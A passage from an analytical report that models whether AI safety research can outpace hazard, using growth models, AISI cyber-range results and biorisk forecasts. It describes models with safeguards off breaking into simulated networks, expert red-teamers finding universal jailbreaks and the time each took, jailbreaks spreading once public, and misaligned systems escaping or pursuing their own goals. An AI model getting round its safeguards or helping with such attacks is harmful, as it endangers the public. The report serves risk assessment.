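### Does wealth grow as fast as danger?

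The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect hazard to decline after a "time of perils" have mostly asserted this without a strong defence. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he thinks Aschenbrenner's original model offers the best argument for the idea, but he objects that consumption drives hazard in that model, while in practice technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. If so, a richer society's willingness to consume less is not a strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

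Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the objection was to an earlier draft and that their current model withstands it. In that model, hazard rises directly with technology and would keep rising if society gave up nothing for safety. This answers part of the objection, but a single variable, A, still determines both how dangerous technology is and how much society can afford to spend on safety.

Suppose instead that dangerous technology grows at one rate and potential consumption at another. A society that holds its consumption constant can then lower hazard only if

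β × (growth of potential consumption) > α × (growth of dangerous technology)

With α = 1 and β = 2, potential consumption must grow more than half as fast as dangerous technology. If AI capability stands for dangerous technology and doubles every 4 months, as in the base case, potential consumption must double in less than 8 months. If potential consumption grows by only 2% a year, β must exceed about 100, which means that giving up 1% of consumption would cut hazard by almost two thirds. That is conceivable at first, since spending on AI safety is a tiny part of the economy and the first few billion dollars might reduce hazard a lot, but it is much harder to believe that every later 1% would have the same effect.

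Timing also matters. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own counterexample, described in the opening section, safety improves on a fixed schedule regardless of technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is eventually certain even though hazard declines every year. But if hazard starts at 1% a year, cumulative hazard takes about 2,600 years to reach 1.

For AI, the turn toward safety might come late or never. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives a lack of coordination as one possible cause. Another is that developers might lock in a transformative AI system's values before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion about speed. They cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that current policy is far from optimal.

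Trammell and Aschenbrenner restate two models by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, his "Russian roulette" model of 2016 and his AI model of 2024. In their restatement, the hazard comes instead from advancing technology, and each doubling of technology carries the same risk however fast it happens. Steady exponential growth then produces a constant hazard, so the effective elasticity is zero and safeguards need only keep pace with the falling ceiling.

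In Jones's models, speed makes no difference to the total risk, so what matters is when to stop. If γ is above 1, even unlimited consumption adds only a limited amount to welfare, and the planner halts at a finite level of technology. According to *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter article on these models, Jones accepts more risk if AI also helps people live longer, because that benefit directly offsets the danger of dying in a catastrophe.

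Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the possibility that experiments become disproportionately more dangerous when more of them happen at once. In that case, the growth rate that minimizes total risk may be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive" (December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

None of these results shows that research can deliver enough safety. Aschenbrenner conceded in the abstract of his original draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable if hazard grows strongly with the scale of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

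### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* covers only the takeoff described in the opening section, from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this takeoff takes 18 months. A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to the stock of safety knowledge introduced earlier, so a month of it lowers the hazard of the current model and every later one.

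At full speed the company uses 5% of its computing power for safety. A month of this usual effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard, which amounts to one halving every 8 months. Moving more computing power into safety speeds up learning, but with sharply diminishing returns:

learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from studying models the company has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5% to 100% multiplies it by 20, so this half speeds up by a factor of √20, or about 4.47. Total learning speed is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.47, or about 2.74 times the usual speed.

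| Share of computing power used for safety | Learning speed | Hazard halves every |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 16 months |
| 5% (usual) | 1 | 8 months |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5 months |
| 55% | 2.16 | 3.7 months |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 months |

The halving times apply to a model of fixed capability, so they can be compared with the halving time of the residual share. In the base case, the residual share must halve every 3.4 months, which would take 68% of the company's computing power. Capability research at full speed uses 50%, so the company could not do both even if it served no customers.

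Slowing capability research lowers the required rate of safety improvement and frees computing power for safety research. Suppose the company keeps 45% of its computing power for customers, and capability's growth rate scales with the square root of the share used for capability research. At a 50% share, capability doubles every 4 months. If the company cuts that share to about 24% and raises safety's share to 31%, capability doubles every 5.7 months. Safety research then halves the residual share every 4.6 months, just fast enough to stay under the falling ceiling. This calculation combines the base case with Gan's figures for learning, so it only illustrates the size of the shift.

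In the model, how fast safety researchers learn depends on safety's share of computing power, while the speed of capability research depends on the amount of computing power it receives. Total computing power grows eightfold over the 18 months, which speeds up capability research but not safety research. If larger experiments also taught safety researchers more, the outlook would be better than the table suggests.

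### How productive safety research has to be

As the previous section showed, safety research must deliver 5.8 halvings to bring the final model under the ceiling. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is 17.2 months. Gan allows development to last 30 months, which is the 18 months at full speed plus the year a rival would need to catch up.

If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, each halving takes longer. At 57% of the assumed productivity, the 5.8 halvings take the full 30 months. Below that, no rule for allocating computing power can satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline, because even a company that did only safety research would not learn enough in time.

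| Productivity, relative to the assumed value | Hazard removed by a month of usual effort | Months for 5.8 halvings, all computing power on safety | Can the company meet both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 34 | No |
| 0.57 | 4.8% | 30 | No policy known |
| 0.69 | 5.8% | 25 | Yes, by learning first |
| 1 | 8.3% | 17 | Yes, at a lower cost to customers |

Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor proved that none exists.

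The ceiling in this scenario is loose. It caps hazard at 0.0492 a month for all companies together, and 30 months at that level would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. A ceiling that started at the same level and halved every 24 months would be 2.4 times lower after 30 months. The company would then need 7.1 halvings, and the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.70. If capability stopped growing after that, the company would need only one more halving every 24 months to stay under the falling ceiling. The usual 5% effort would be enough if productivity was at least a third of the assumed value.

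### Learning first, then resuming development

Under the policy that works at a productivity of 0.69, the company stops advancing capability for a year and puts all of its computing power into safety. It then resumes development and reaches every milestone exactly a year later than it would have at full speed.

This works because computing power doubles every 6 months, so it quadruples while the company waits a year. Capability research that once needed 50% of the company's computing power then needs 12.5% to follow the same path, which leaves 87.5% for safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the year of learning provides 2.8 halvings and the research done during development provides another 4, for a total of 6.8. The final model's operating hazard alone requires 5.8. Advancing capability at full speed adds an equal amount of step hazard, which doubles the total hazard and so requires one more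 halving.

The chance of catastrophe is 8% under this policy, against 75% in the full-speed scenario. If productivity is at the assumed value, the chance is 2%. But customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. When the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed value, a version with a smaller loss to customers is enough. The company learns for 7.5 months and then gives 21% of its computing power to capability, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers lose 4.1% of five-year value, but the chance of catastrophe returns to 8%.

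The year of learning is not enough by itself. If the company returned to its usual 5% safety effort when development resumed, it would need a productivity of 1.08 to stay under the ceiling, slightly more than Gan assumes.

Early learning also has to remain useful. In the variant where half the knowledge loses its value, the two-stage policy would need higher productivity than assumed, even if all spare computing power went to safety.

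### When delay helps and when it backfires

A month's pause is worthwhile if the knowledge it adds removes more future hazard than the pause itself creates. For a short pause, the hazard saved per month is

(monthly learning) × (hazard still ahead) − (hazard of standing still)

At the start of Gan's scenario, with the usual safety effort, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. The starting model is fairly safe and almost all of the danger lies ahead, so new knowledge can prevent a lot of harm. Late in development, the model is dangerous and less of the danger lies ahead. After month 15.9, waiting with that model does more harm than the added knowledge prevents.

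A 12-month pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, which would favour a later pause. If productivity triples during development and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to pause is month 9.2, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Perfect timing reduces the risk much less than pausing at all does.

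A late pause may also start after hazard has passed the ceiling. At the scenario's ceiling, a 12-month pause is too short whenever it starts if safety effort then drops back to 5%. An immediate pause would have to last 17.2 months, or 35.5 months if productivity triples and half of the early knowledge fades.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing AI development can raise the chance of catastrophe. A rule that permanently limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power extends development to 30 months, and the longer exposure raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring researchers to use AI models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end of development, when the models are most dangerous.

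A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it, because the company resumes with more computing power and passes through the dangerous late stage faster. This advantage disappears for pauses that begin after month 12.8. It also depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If sudden progress is disproportionately dangerous, the faster catch-up could increase the risk.

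Gan tested several rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Moving computing power into safety early reduced the chance of catastrophe under all ten. The effect of a ceiling ranged from cutting that chance by 74 points to raising it by 24. A ceiling slows the company only once hazard is already high, and if safety research is unproductive, the company then spends a long time at a dangerous level.

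### The judgments behind the numbers

Nobody has measured safety research in units of hazard. Gan worked backwards to the figure of 8.3% a month from the AI Futures Project's estimates of 75% at full speed and 40% with a regulated slowdown. He treated the slowdown as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual safety effort, and calculated how much each month must achieve to produce the drop. The figure therefore contains no evidence about safety research beyond those two judgments. Because it was derived from the group's estimates, it also gives the same halving time as they did in the opening section, 8 months at the usual effort.

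The 18-month development period and the year of permissible delay are also the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan chose other inputs for illustration, including the square-root returns to safety computing power and the even split between state and step hazard. Doubling the full-speed development period to 36 months lowers the minimum productivity only from 0.57 to 0.50, but it raises the share of five-year service value lost by learning first from 13% to 43%.

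The 75% full-speed risk affects the results more than Gan's robustness test suggests. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, and Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The minimum productivity stayed the same because Gan lowered the ceiling in proportion to the hazard. If full-speed risk were 10% but a regulator kept the ceiling at 0.0492 a month, the final model would need 2.1 halvings instead of 5.8. The usual safety effort could achieve them in about 17 months. Step hazard would add one more halving for a company that kept developing at full speed, and the usual effort would then take about 25 months.

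A regulator cannot derive a lower bound from Amodei's argument that current models have made safety research more productive, even if it is correct. A bound would require evidence of how much a known amount of research reduces the hazard of later models, and how much of that protection remains as those models become more capable.

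## How fast hazard would grow without safeguards

Researchers know somewhat more about how fast danger grows than about how productive safety research is. They have many measurements of how fast capability grows, but mainly expert forecasts of how much hazard increases with capability, and only scattered counts of how exposure grows.

### Capability doubling times

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. Task length is how long skilled people took when METR timed them, so a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. METR's figures show the horizon doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or growing sevenfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding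 past earlier projections* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applies the same idea to cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber time horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, based on an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per task. This raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend, and in May AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend. Because the estimated doubling time nearly halved in three months, it is a weak basis for forecasting several years ahead.

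By then the tests had also become too easy. Both models solved almost all of AISI's longest tasks within the token limit, and without it they would have succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Any time horizon, including METR's, can run into this problem, because researchers need tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which it starts to fail. AISI also found that giving agents more computing power changes both their measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to advance. The 4.7-month figure therefore applies to a fixed token limit, and an attacker who can pay for more computing power might see a different rate.

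Not everyone thinks progress has sped up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described the same generation of models as "on trend". It also noted that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used cyber benchmark, so CyBench can no longer distinguish Mythos from stronger models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. It has no meaningful doubling time because its points, like degrees Celsius, measure differences, and doubling the score doesn't mean doubling capability. Using the index in the required-rate formula would require knowing how much hazard grows per point. If unprotected hazard doubled every 10 points and the index rose by 20 points a year, that hazard would double every 6 months. Nobody has measured how hazard grows per point,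 so the index can show whether progress is speeding up but not how fast danger grows.

### Simulated attacks with the safeguards off

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into and move through. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

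These early ranges were easier than a well-defended network because they had no human defenders or defensive software and did not penalize a model for actions that would trigger an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, and it set out to build harder tests.

The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026. AISI spent five months building it with help from the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research networks. The company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, keeps a dedicated workstation for administrators and runs automated protection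 on its machines. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. AISI told the models only their objective, which was to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator account.

Experts planted a chain of weaknesses in the earlier ranges for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model has to find a way in that the designers missed.

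| Range | Task | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Attack on a hardened company network, with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

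AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI calls the rate of progress since April "striking" and says it has no evidence of a slowdown.

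The step from The Last Ones to Zero Energy took less than eight months, but it gives no doubling time because nobody has placed the two ranges on a common scale. The contrast between the OpenAI models doesn't give one either. A dozen failures in a row would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 22%, so a jump from no successes to nearly 100% might be a fivefold rise or a thousandfold one.

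### From a solved range to a real attack

A cyber range measures almost the whole attack, while a general benchmark measures skills that might contribute to harm. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also states that AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. This sets the developer's contribution to the residual share at 1 in the accounting identity. If AISI had tested the public versions, a low score could have meant that a model was weak or that it refused to help, and a change in score between versions would have combined changes in capability with changes in refusals.

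A success rate on a range measures only the chance that an attempt succeeds against one particular network. The hazard rate also depends on the number of attempts and on how often a success leads to a catastrophe. If a thousand attempts a year each had a 1% chance of success, and one success in 10,000 led to a catastrophe, the hazard rate would be 0.1% a year. A model that raised the success rate to 50% would multiply the hazard rate by 50, and later models could at most double it by succeeding more often.

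Several features of Zero Energy made it easier than a real target. No human or AI team was watching for the intrusion. AISI turned off some of Windows' built-in security features because they did not run well inside the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that the models started from "a position of assumed compromise", so the attack began after a stage that often stops real intruders.

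However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, since better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. The NCSC also says many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks unaided. But he warns that the test offers no evidence that they could evade a capable security team.

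*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, suggests that trouble evading detection may be what most limits AI attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas GPT-6 Astra later solved AISI's hardened range every time. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's range did not penalize easily detected attacks. If real attacks fail mainly because someone notices them, the hazard grew much less between these two models than the Zero Energy results imply.

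Open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, and anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, open models with that lag have 36% to 55% of the frontier's horizon. With e = 1 and equal use, they would also carry 36% to 55% of its unprotected hazard, and filters on closed models could not reduce the hazard from open ones. The gap may widen again, since AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

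### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Cyber tests measure a capability, so the hazard has to be inferred. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate a hazard rate directly, as the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants gave a baseline probability, then revised it for 13 scenarios in which large language models had reached a stated capability by early 2026.

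The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar estimates.

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is a fivefold increase in hazard, or 2.3 doublings. The elasticity depends on how many times capability doubled over the same step, which the study does not report. The possibilities below assume that capability doubles every 4 months.

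| Time taken to reach the virology result | Doublings of capability | Implied e | Hazard doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2 | 1.2 | 3.4 months |
| 1 year | 3 | 0.8 | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 6 | 0.4 | 10 months |
| 5 years | 15 | 0.15 | 26 months |

Most participants expected the result only after 2030, which corresponds to the last row. But the Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts' risk estimates were right despite the error in timing, e was above 1 over that period.

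The experts may have been wrong about the risk too. An expert who expects no AI to pass a test until the 2030s probably imagines that the one that does will also be formidable in other ways. If a more limited system passes early, progress is faster than the expert expected, but the system is less dangerous than the one they imagined. The experts' 1.5% estimate may therefore apply to a stronger system than o3.

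The baseline creates an error in the opposite direction, because some human-caused epidemics would have nothing to do with AI. Suppose that 0.25 of the 0.3 percentage points came from laboratory accidents and attacks without AI. The AI-related part would then rise from 0.05% to 1.25%, a factor of 25 instead of 5, and the implied elasticity would double. Growth in the total understates how strongly AI hazard responds to capability as long as other causes make up most of the total.

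Experts in the study also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% and estimated that it would fall to 0.4% with two measures combined. One required AI companies to keep their models' weights private and to protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards). The other required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

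These measures leave a residual share of 0.4/1.25, or 32%, of the whole risk. They leave 0.1 of the 0.95 percentage points above the 0.3% baseline, or 11%, which is the better estimate of q for AI-related hazard. Both figures are ratios of group medians, so they may not match any one expert's view. A reduction to 11% equals 3.2 halvings. In the base case, safeguards must achieve another reduction of that size every 11 months, but society can adopt these laws and security practices only once. Much of the benefit may also come from DNA screening, which AI companies do not control.

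### What novices can do in a laboratory

A model that answers virology questions well may be little help to someone who has never handled cells. In a randomized laboratory trial published in 2026, novices with access to AI models from mid-2025 did not do significantly better than novices without access. The result does not rule out a modest benefit, and it applies only to models of that time, but o3 had already matched leading virologists on the troubleshooting test by then. In the forecasting study, experts gave similar risks for an AI that passed that test and an AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The trial suggests that these two conditions can arrive at quite different times, and that e, measured against test scores, can be close to zero even while the scores rise quickly.

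Practical ability matters more for hazard, as *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows with a simple model based on historical cases, expert estimates and comparable events. In this model, if AI enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. This adds an expected 12,000 deaths a year, or about $100 billion in harm. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

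The increase is nearly sevenfold, or 2.7 doublings. If hazard is proportional to the number of capable people, raising the capable share of graduates from 10% to 100% would multiply the added risk by at most 10. Growth beyond that would require more people who want to attack, deadlier pathogens, or help for people without a degree. In this model, hazard would be flat while novices fail in the laboratory, rise steeply once AI can guide them past the practical obstacles, and then level off.

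### Users, agents and attempts

The right measure of exposure depends on how the catastrophe would happen. For misuse, it is the number of people with harmful aims who have access. That number probably grows more slowly than total users, because determined attackers may be among the first to adopt a new tool. A service that one person in eight already uses can double its users only three more times, but the number of attempts per attacker is not limited by the size of the population.

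For misalignment, the relevant count is the number of agents running, which equals the computing power devoted to them divided by the computing power each one needs. If total computing power doubles every 6 months, as in Gan's model, and both the share devoted to agents and the computing power per agent stay constant, the number of agents also doubles every 6 months. If the computing power per agent instead doubles every year because agents work on longer tasks, their number doubles once a year. Hazard might grow faster than the number of agents if they can cooperate, since a thousand agents working together can attempt things that no single agent could.

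Falling costs also increase exposure. At the median costs in the Zero Energy test, a criminal with $10,000 could pay for 23 runs of GPT-6 Astra or 59 of GPT-6.2 Astra. If three months of progress separate the two models, the price of a successful run halved every 2.2 months, though two models are too few to establish a trend. An analyst who counts cheaper attempts as exposure must exclude them from the elasticity to avoid counting the same improvement twice.

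Reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks suggest that volume has mattered more than new abilities so far. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more of these reports in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Under steady exponential growth, reports would have to double about once a month to produce this increase. The growth was probably not steady, since the NCSC noticed a marked rise from September and its new guidance in November may have prompted more reporting. The NCSC said that the attackers used known weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the changes were in the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks.

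None of this gives a growth rate for exposure to catastrophe. The reported attacks were mostly small, and a tenfold rise in small attacks need not mean a tenfold rise in attempts to cause a disaster. It is reasonable to assume that exposure doubles every 6 months to 2 years where agents or automated attempts drive the hazard. Exposure may grow more slowly where a person has to do physical work for each attempt.

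### Why the elasticity may be far from 1

Long chains of steps can push e well above 1. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and a single mistake ends it. A model that fails at 10% of steps completes the attack 3.4% of the time. Halving the failure rate to 5% raises the success rate to 19%, nearly six times as high. If halving the failure rate counts as doubling capability, e is about 2.5 over this range. It falls to about 1.2 with the next halving, which raises the success rate to 44%, and to about 0.6 with the one after that, which raises it to 67%. A real agent can often retry a failed step, so its success rate would start higher and rise less steeply.

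Bottlenecks outside AI lower e. If an attack takes 100 days, 60 at a computer and 40 in a laboratory, an AI that reduced the computer work to nothing would let the attacker make 2.5 times as many attempts a year, and further progress in software would add nothing. Cyberattacks have fewer physical steps, but attackers may still need to evade a security team or find a target whose failure would be catastrophic.

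Developers build thresholds into their safety rules. OpenAI places a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Such definitions imply a jump in danger at a particular level. The total hazard rises more smoothly if targets vary in difficulty. Suppose that each doubling of capability makes another 5% of networks vulnerable. Moving from 5% to 10% doubles the number of vulnerable networks, but moving from 10% to 15% raises it by only half, so e falls from 1 to about 0.6. But if many networks share the same software flaw, a single advance could expose them all.

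Defenders can use the same models as attackers. In a two-week exercise, AISI had frontier models search a copy of its own research platform for configuration errors, and its staff fixed several real problems the models found. Defenders can search their systems before an attacker does, and they can use a closed model's full abilities where its developer allows it. However, attackers need only one flaw, and repairs take time. Organisations would have to work much faster, and Haigh advises them to patch within hours instead of days.

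Stronger defence can lower either e or q, depending on what counts as a safeguard. Better network security slows the growth of unprotected hazard (e) if it is treated as part of the wider world, and reduces the residual share (q) if it is treated as a safeguard. Either choice works, but a government that credited the same security programme with lowering both would overstate its progress.

### A range for unprotected hazard

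Combining these estimates gives doubling times for hazard without safeguards that differ by a factor of 16. The last column adds the ceiling that halves every 24 months.

| Assumptions | Unprotected hazard doubles every | Growth per year | Residual share must halve every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic forecasts, with the step taking 5 years | 26 months | 1.4-fold | 12.5 months |
| Capability doubles every 8 months, e = 0.5, constant exposure | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 9.6 months |
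| Capability doubles every 4.7 months, e = 1, constant exposure | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 3.9 months |
| The same, with exposure doubling yearly | 3.4 months | 12-fold | 3 months |
| Capability doubles every 4.2 months, e = 2, exposure doubles every 6 months | 1.6 months | 210-fold | 1.5 months |

The last row could describe a few months around a threshold, but it could hardly describe several years, because success rates cannot exceed 100%. The first row relies on a timetable that has already proved wrong. A range of about 3 to 16 months fits the evidence better. Cyberattacks probably belong near the fast end, because AI's measured cyber capabilities double every few months and few physical steps slow an attack down. Biological attacks could belong near the slow end until AI helps novices succeed in the laboratory, and then move quickly toward the fast end.

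The range for loss of human control is mostly guesswork. Hacking skill would help a misaligned system escape or spread, so the cyber results are relevant, but they measure what a system could do, not how likely it is to try. The cyber figures would be a fair guide if that likelihood stayed constant as skills grew, but hazard would grow faster if stronger models were also more inclined to pursue their own goals.

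Over two years, unprotected hazard would grow 2.8-fold at the slow end of this range and 256-fold at the fast end.

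## Red-team tests of safeguards against misuse

The best evidence that safeguards can keep pace comes from red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model answer requests that its developer has forbidden. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Finding one took 10 minutes for the earlier model and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for the later one.

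If hazard falls in proportion to the effort that an attack requires, a 40-fold rise in six months gives a halving time of

T = 6 × ln 2 / ln 40 = 1.1 months

That is three times as fast as the 3.4 months in the base case. The base case requires a 3.4-fold cut in hazard over six months, so the improvement would be enough even if hazard fell only with the cube root of effort. A full 40-fold cut would cover 18 months of the base case, so the developer could have spent the following year without improving its safeguards.

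### What the 40-fold rise measures

The 10 minutes and the 7 hours measure different kinds of work. The tester found and applied a public attack against the earlier model, but the later model required a new one. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. If inventing it took two hours, the time needed to discover an attack rose only 3.5-fold and the halving time was 3.3 months, almost exactly what the base case requires.

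AISI does not say who made the two models. If they came from different companies, part of the rise reflects a difference between companies rather than progress over time. Xander Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, that the latest models from different developers might take from 30 minutes to 5 hours to break. Dividing the 40-fold rise by that tenfold spread leaves a fourfold rise, or a halving time of 3 months. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

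Biology is also one of the categories developers defend best. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Outside biology, that model was no better protected than the weaker model in AISI's comparison.

AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of protection: training models to refuse, monitoring conversations in real time, and finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly. There is little sign that greater capability improves safeguards by itself. In a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. If safeguards did improve automatically with capability, capability could safely grow faster. Instead, further improvement depends on developers continuing to fund it.

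### From effort to hazard

Safeguards can still be useful even though AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. His goal is therefore to make finding such a prompt cost more than attackers can spend. How much this reduces hazard depends on attackers' budgets.

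Suppose there are 100 potential attackers, and the few with the most patience are also the most dangerous.

| Group | Number of attackers | Hours each will spend on a jailbreak | Share of hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 90 | 1 | 20% |
| Committed | 9 | 20 | 30% |
| Well resourced | 1 | 1,000 | 50% |

When a jailbreak takes 10 minutes, all 100 attackers succeed. When it takes 7 hours, the 90 casual attackers give up. The number of successful attackers falls tenfold, but hazard falls by only 20%. A 20% fall over six months corresponds to a halving time of 19 months. Raising the effort above 20 hours would stop the committed group as well, but hazard would then stay the same until a jailbreak took more than 1,000 hours. Hazard falls in proportion to the increase in effort only if every tenfold increase removes 90% of the remaining hazard, and nobody has measured whether real attackers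 are distributed that way. Someone who expects to spend many months on a biological weapon would hardly be deterred by another seven hours.

The 7 hours may also understate the obstacle. An expert did the work, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that a biological attacker would probably need tailored help at many steps, so frequent refusals and account bans would add up. It makes a similar argument about cyberattacks, which take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own trick, and each trick worked 90% of the time, an attacker would get through 100 exchanges without a refusal about once in 38,000 tries. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because the same trick works every time.

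One person can also find a jailbreak and share it with everyone else. Suppose that a universal jailbreak for a model becomes public four times a year and the developer takes a week to block each one. Anyone who follows the news can then misuse the model for 7.7% of the year, whether each discovery took 7 hours or 70. If the developer blocks each jailbreak within a day, this falls to 1.1%. For casual attackers, then, the speed of repair may matter more than the difficulty of discovery, though a patient attacker can wait for the next leak.

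The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale rates cyber jailbreaks on how hard they are to discover, how much capability they unlock, how wide a range of tasks they cover and how easy they are to use (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The unlocked capability matters most, and the Forum judges it against the other tools available at the time. The same rating will therefore mean different things in 2026 and 2028, so the scale cannot directly show a trend.

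### Tests of models released in 2026

AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it aimed to publish regular editions, but its blog listed no second edition by 25 November 2026. The 40-fold comparison therefore still has only two data points.

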